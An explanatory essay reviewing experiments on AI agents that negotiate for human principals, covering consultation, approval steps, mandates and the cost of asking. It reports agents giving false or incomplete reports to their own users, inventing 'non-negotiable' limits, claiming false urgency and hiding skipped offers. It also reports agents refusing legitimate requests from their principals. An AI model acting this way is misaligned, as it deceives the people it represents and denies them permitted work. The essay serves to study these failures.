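In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, two copies of the same model played one of seven bargaining games, such as selling a bicycle, agreeing on a freelancer's hourly rate or dividing camping supplies. The main comparison covers eight models and 11,200 runs. In half the runs, neither side had a user, and each agent read its principal's preferences. In the other half, one side had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who briefed the agent, answered its questions and had to approve the final deal.

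Two other versions kept the user present but less active. The opening-only user participated fully in the first briefing, then answered everything with "I'll leave it to you." The passive user shared its private information at the start, gave the same reply to every later question, and approved every deal.

| User on one side | Change in that side's payout | Runs in which the agent misled its user | Runs in which it misled the other side |
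|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (baseline) | (no user) | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Consulted throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The last two columns count false or unsupported statements, and the final one also includes promises about things outside the negotiation. The main problem for users was false or incomplete reports about the state of the talks, which occurred in 13% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 misreporting in 46% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.3%.

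The higher payouts seem to come from advice, since the passive user supplied the same facts as the active one and gained nothing. Weaker agents tended to benefit most. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19%, while Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 1.7% could be chance. The adviser was a capable language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a busy purchasing manager may give worse advice or none.

The gains also came mostly in games where one side can win only what the other loses. They were 36% in a simple sale and 26% in a game about splitting $100, but about zero in the two games where the sides divide several kinds of goods and can both benefit from trading. Consultation therefore seems to have helped agents claim a larger share of the surplus more than it helped them find deals that were better for both sides.

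Pan and colleagues don't report agreement rates, and readers can't work them out from the payouts. They express each change in payout as a percentage of the highest average payout in the same game. Suppose each side averages $50 of the $100 without a user, and the side with a user then averages $67.50, a gain of 26% on this scale. The agent could have won $67.50 every time, or $75 in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth, when the talks failed. In the second case, the two principals together lose an average of $10 per negotiation, although the one with the user is better off. The experiment therefore can't show whether consulting a user prevents deadlock or causes it.

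### How a wish becomes a limit

Preference hardening, in which an agent presents its principal's flexible wish as an absolute limit, occurred in 2.9% of runs without a user and 17.4% of runs with one. In one run, the user called its figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable."

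Consultation could lead agents to state false limits in at least three ways. First, a briefing may create targets that weren't there before. Without a user, the seller's agent in the simple sale knows only what the item cost and that more profit is better, so it has little to exaggerate. Second, agents with a user bargained for longer, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9, so they had more chances to overstate something. Third, the models may be imitating accountable human representatives. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

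Falsely calling a position "non-negotiable" had little correlation with the agent's payout (0.08). The tactic may do more harm outside the experiment, where the other side can walk away. In the experiment, agents could only make a proposal, consult their user or accept. An agent that heard a false "non-negotiable" had to keep bargaining until the turns ran out, which could waste time.

Pan and colleagues publish one run, with a user on each side, in which an agent gave its own user a false limit. Two campers were dividing food, water and firewood, and each would get 5 points if they reached no deal. One agent proposed a division worth 16 points to its user, and the other side accepted. The agent then told its user that 16 points fell short of an "acceptable minimum" of 19 and suggested refusing, although the user's instructions contained no such minimum. In its private notes, the simulated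 user recognised the 19 points as a soft target and concluded that it should accept, but it sent a refusal. The deal fell through for the time being, although both users had reason to want it.

### Asking for approval and asking for a supervisor

Liu's benchmark is a better test of flexible authority because its agents can end the talks. They must also ask the principal about offers in a middle range. Asking takes one of an agent's ten turns, and the principal always approves an offer at or above the floor.

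Liu tested a simple program that asks when it should, keeps secrets and requests a supervisor when the other side claims to have reached its final offer. It handled 92% of the scenarios correctly, compared with 75% for the best language model and 6% for the weakest. Liu also tested a program that never concedes. The counterparty, which leaves after repeated unrealistic demands, walked away from that program 97% of the time.

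Principals sometimes tightened the floor during the talks, and 13% of the agreements that followed such a change met the old floor but not the new one. A principal that can relax a limit by message can presumably also tighten one, so any outside check on the agent's decisions has to be updated at the same time as the agent's instructions.

The other side's negotiator can also lack authority. In one tactic, a company's representative claims that an offer is final and nobody else can help, although a supervisor with more authority is available. The agent needs to ask for that supervisor, but the models did so in only 56% of cases. In the rest, they treated a limit on the representative as a limit on the company. Two AI agents negotiating with each other could both make this mistake, each waiting for the other to concede when either could have asked for someone with the authority to do so.

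#### Loyal agents that refuse too much

An agent also has to tell its principal's instructions from the other side's pressure. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested this with 75 situations that they call PrincipalBench. The agent talks to its principal in one channel and to a counterparty in another. It fails if it reveals a secret, gives in to pressure, or refuses a legitimate request from its own side. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills by phone.)

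Nine of the 13 models failed in less than 20% of cases, through a mixture of leaks and refusals. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, almost always because they refused something their principal wanted. These three seldom leaked, so a test that measured only secrecy would have ranked them highly. The remaining model's failure rate fell between the two groups. Most of the 13 are from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions may behave differently.

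Li and Shi also wrote rules to make agents more loyal. Under one rule, an agent given a conditional permission, such as "you may offer up to $50 once", should hold it in reserve and keep the amount secret, because offering the $50 at the start turns a fallback into an opening bid. The same applies when a principal relaxes a floor during the talks. If the seller lowers the limit from $960 to $930, the agent should still try for $940 first.

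The rules require the agent to treat the counterparty as an untrustworthy stranger, and as a serious side effect, the agent sometimes mistook its own principal for that stranger. In 12 situations designed to provoke this, it refused the principal's request nine times. Labeling each message with its sender reduced the refusals to three. Without such a label, if the seller it represents writes "take the $940", the agent might resist the message as another pressure tactic.

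When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a version of the rules, the model committed fewer breaches, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26% and its share of correctly handled scenarios fell by 7 percentage points. Li and Shi found a similar trade-off between leaks and refusals with every training method they tried, and argue that it is structural. Their evidence covers a few methods on small models, so it seems safer to call the trade-off persistent. They also cite a much larger-scale case, in which Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 to resist adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty, and removed that training for Opus 4.8. The newer model was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

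### A friendly market with nobody to ask

Anthropic's Project Deal is the main trial with real people and real goods in which agents had full discretion. It ran in December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in April 2026. The 69 participating employees each received $100 to spend. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but participants exchanged goods based on only one run, which produced 186 deals.

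Because the agents did not consult the people they represented, at least one made an odd purchase, buying an employee the same snowboard he already owned. People still rated the deals as fair overall and were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Some participants asked for a tough negotiator ("negotiate hard and lowball at first") and others for a pleasant one. Items from sellers who wanted a tough negotiator were 5 percentage points more likely to sell, and buyers who wanted one paid 56 cents more, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Sellers who wanted a tough negotiator also got about $6 more per item, nearly all of it because their asking prices were about $26 higher than other sellers'.

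These results don't establish that toughness is harmless. Given the reported p-value of 0.43, toughness could do anything from lowering the chance of a sale by about 8 percentage points to raising it by about 18. Anthropic also didn't assign the instructions at random. Claude read the interviews afterwards and judged which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

A market like this is unlikely to produce deadlock. The participants were colleagues who would meet to exchange the goods, and one told his agent that he wanted to seem nice and "not a haggler." They were spending their employer's money on things they could do without. An agent that couldn't reach a deal with one seller could turn to hundreds of other items. Participants listed more than 500 items, and well over half went unsold, but the published results don't separate failed negotiations from items that nobody wanted.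 They also don't show how many unsold items had a buyer willing to pay more than the owner's true minimum, which would indicate a mandate conflict.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), suggests that a short briefing leaves out a lot. Employees in six offices traded books through agents after a five-minute chat. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking put a pair of books in the same order as its principal's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their principals, and much less because of how they traded. A price limit based on a similar chat is probably a rough guess too, and an agent that can ask again when a real offer arrives has a chance to correct it.

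### Supplier talks, payment mandates and lawyers

Companies that negotiate with suppliers through software usually give it authority in advance, because they use it for contracts too small to be worth a buyer's time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) adds that this spreads mistakes as well as gains, because the same agent behaves the same way in every contract. It cites research by Van Hoek and colleagues, who described Walmart's first trial in 2022. The software, which predates current language models, reached deals with 64% of 89 suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average.

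The rate is encouraging, but it's hard to interpret without knowing the range of terms that Walmart's buyers allowed. The other 32 or so suppliers may have wanted terms that Walmart would never accept, or terms that fell just outside the range but that a buyer would have approved over the phone. Failure probably also did little harm, because a supplier that turns down new terms can often continue under the old ones. Two companies bargaining over a first contract have no old terms to fall back on. The suppliers in the trial were also people, who could use their own judgment even if the software could not.

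Payment protocols limit the agent's authority more strictly. Under Google's protocol, an agent whose signed mandate has a limit of $940 can't pay $960, whatever it has said in conversation. The first public version also gave each mandate an expiry time and let users require confirmation of the final basket.

Mandate expiry and the confirmation step resemble an exit and a way to consult, but they don't help when a negotiation is stuck. An expired mandate removes the agent's power to pay but doesn't make it tell the seller that the talks are over. The confirmation step comes only once the agent has a purchase to confirm, so a buyer's agent stuck at $940 while the seller holds out for $960 cannot use it. That agent needs a separate instruction to ask the user for a new mandate or to leave.

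How an agent should act between signature and payment is still unsettled. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how agents should represent people in matters such as prices, customer-service disputes and pay. According to two people with knowledge of the talks, the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side.

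Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle. The lawyer must promptly pass on a settlement offer unless the client has already said that such an offer is acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to decide. These rules are close to Liu's three ranges. They also require the lawyer to report offers, whereas a typical software mandate only permits the agent to ask.

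### What a question costs

The most obvious drawback of consulting a person is delay, which the trials hardly measure. Outside the trials, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude come from agents waiting for human input. According to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic uses AI more than almost any other company, and these agents do general office work, but a purchasing department with thousands of open negotiations would face the same shortage of attention.

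For a single sale, waiting for an answer is usually worth it. If the $100 joint gain from the machine deal shrinks by 5% a day, waiting a day costs the two principals $5 in total, while losing the deal costs them the full $100.

For a company with thousands of negotiations, the manager's time matters more. Suppose each question takes five minutes and costs the seller $5, and a deal at $940 is worth $40 to the seller. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the answer rescues a deal exceeds one in eight. An offer of $940 against a provisional limit of $960 probably passes that test. An offer of $600 doesn't, so the agent should leave without asking. The range of offers that an agent must ask about therefore needs a lower bound as well as an upper one, and the lower bound can be well above zero even if the principal doesn't reveal its exact reservation value.

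A manager who is asked too many questions may also tire and start to approve everything, like the passive user in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. That user gained nothing in payout, and its agent still misled it in 8.6% of runs. In one run, the agent promised a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead and blamed "the system". A principal who has stopped reading the questions would save time by giving the agent full authority to decide and relying on a check in code.

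#### Leaks

Even if the agent doesn't know the $900 figure, the buyer can learn something from its pause to consult the seller. If the seller's agent refuses $920 immediately and then takes an hour over $940, the buyer learns that $940 might be enough. Agents can also reveal more than they need to when they tell the buyer they are consulting the seller. In Li and Shi's invented example of a car sale, the agent says that it will check with the seller and adds that she is "pretty motivated". A platform could hide the signal by having every agent pause at fixed times, whether or not it has anything to ask.

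An agent can also reveal the limits of its authority. In up to 20% of episodes in Liu's tests, models told the other side the price they could accept without asking first, and the scripted counterparty exploited it. In the machine sale, a buyer who learns that the seller's agent can agree to $960 on its own has little reason to offer $970.

#### Pressure on the principal

An agent that needs its user's approval has a reason to argue for it. In the run with the camping supplies, the other camper's agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no clock. Agents made such unsupported claims of urgency in 2.5% of the runs by Pan and colleagues, and in 12% of those with Claude Haiku 4.5.

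Much of the trouble arose at the final approval step. In a smaller set of runs with four of the models, removing that step reduced the share of runs in which agents misled their users from 13.4% to 4.3%, and the payout gain hardly changed (22.5% instead of 24.0%). Users could still give advice during the talks. But without final approval, the agent can commit the principal to terms that nobody has checked.

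A better remedy may be to have the software, rather than the agent, state the terms of the deal. In one run, an agent told its user that the other side had offered two hats and a ball, when it had offered only the hats. The user said yes, but the software attached the real terms to the final request, and the user noticed the difference and refused.

Exact terms don't expose every false report. Another user told its agent to offer $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent agreed, accepted $43 without making the offer, then told the user that the other side had held firm. The terms on the screen were correct, and the user approved them. Only the record of the talks would have shown that the agent never made the $42 offer. When Pan and colleagues let users see that record, agents misled them about as often as before, in 13.9% of runs, so a platform that wants to catch this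 would have to compare the agent's report with the record.
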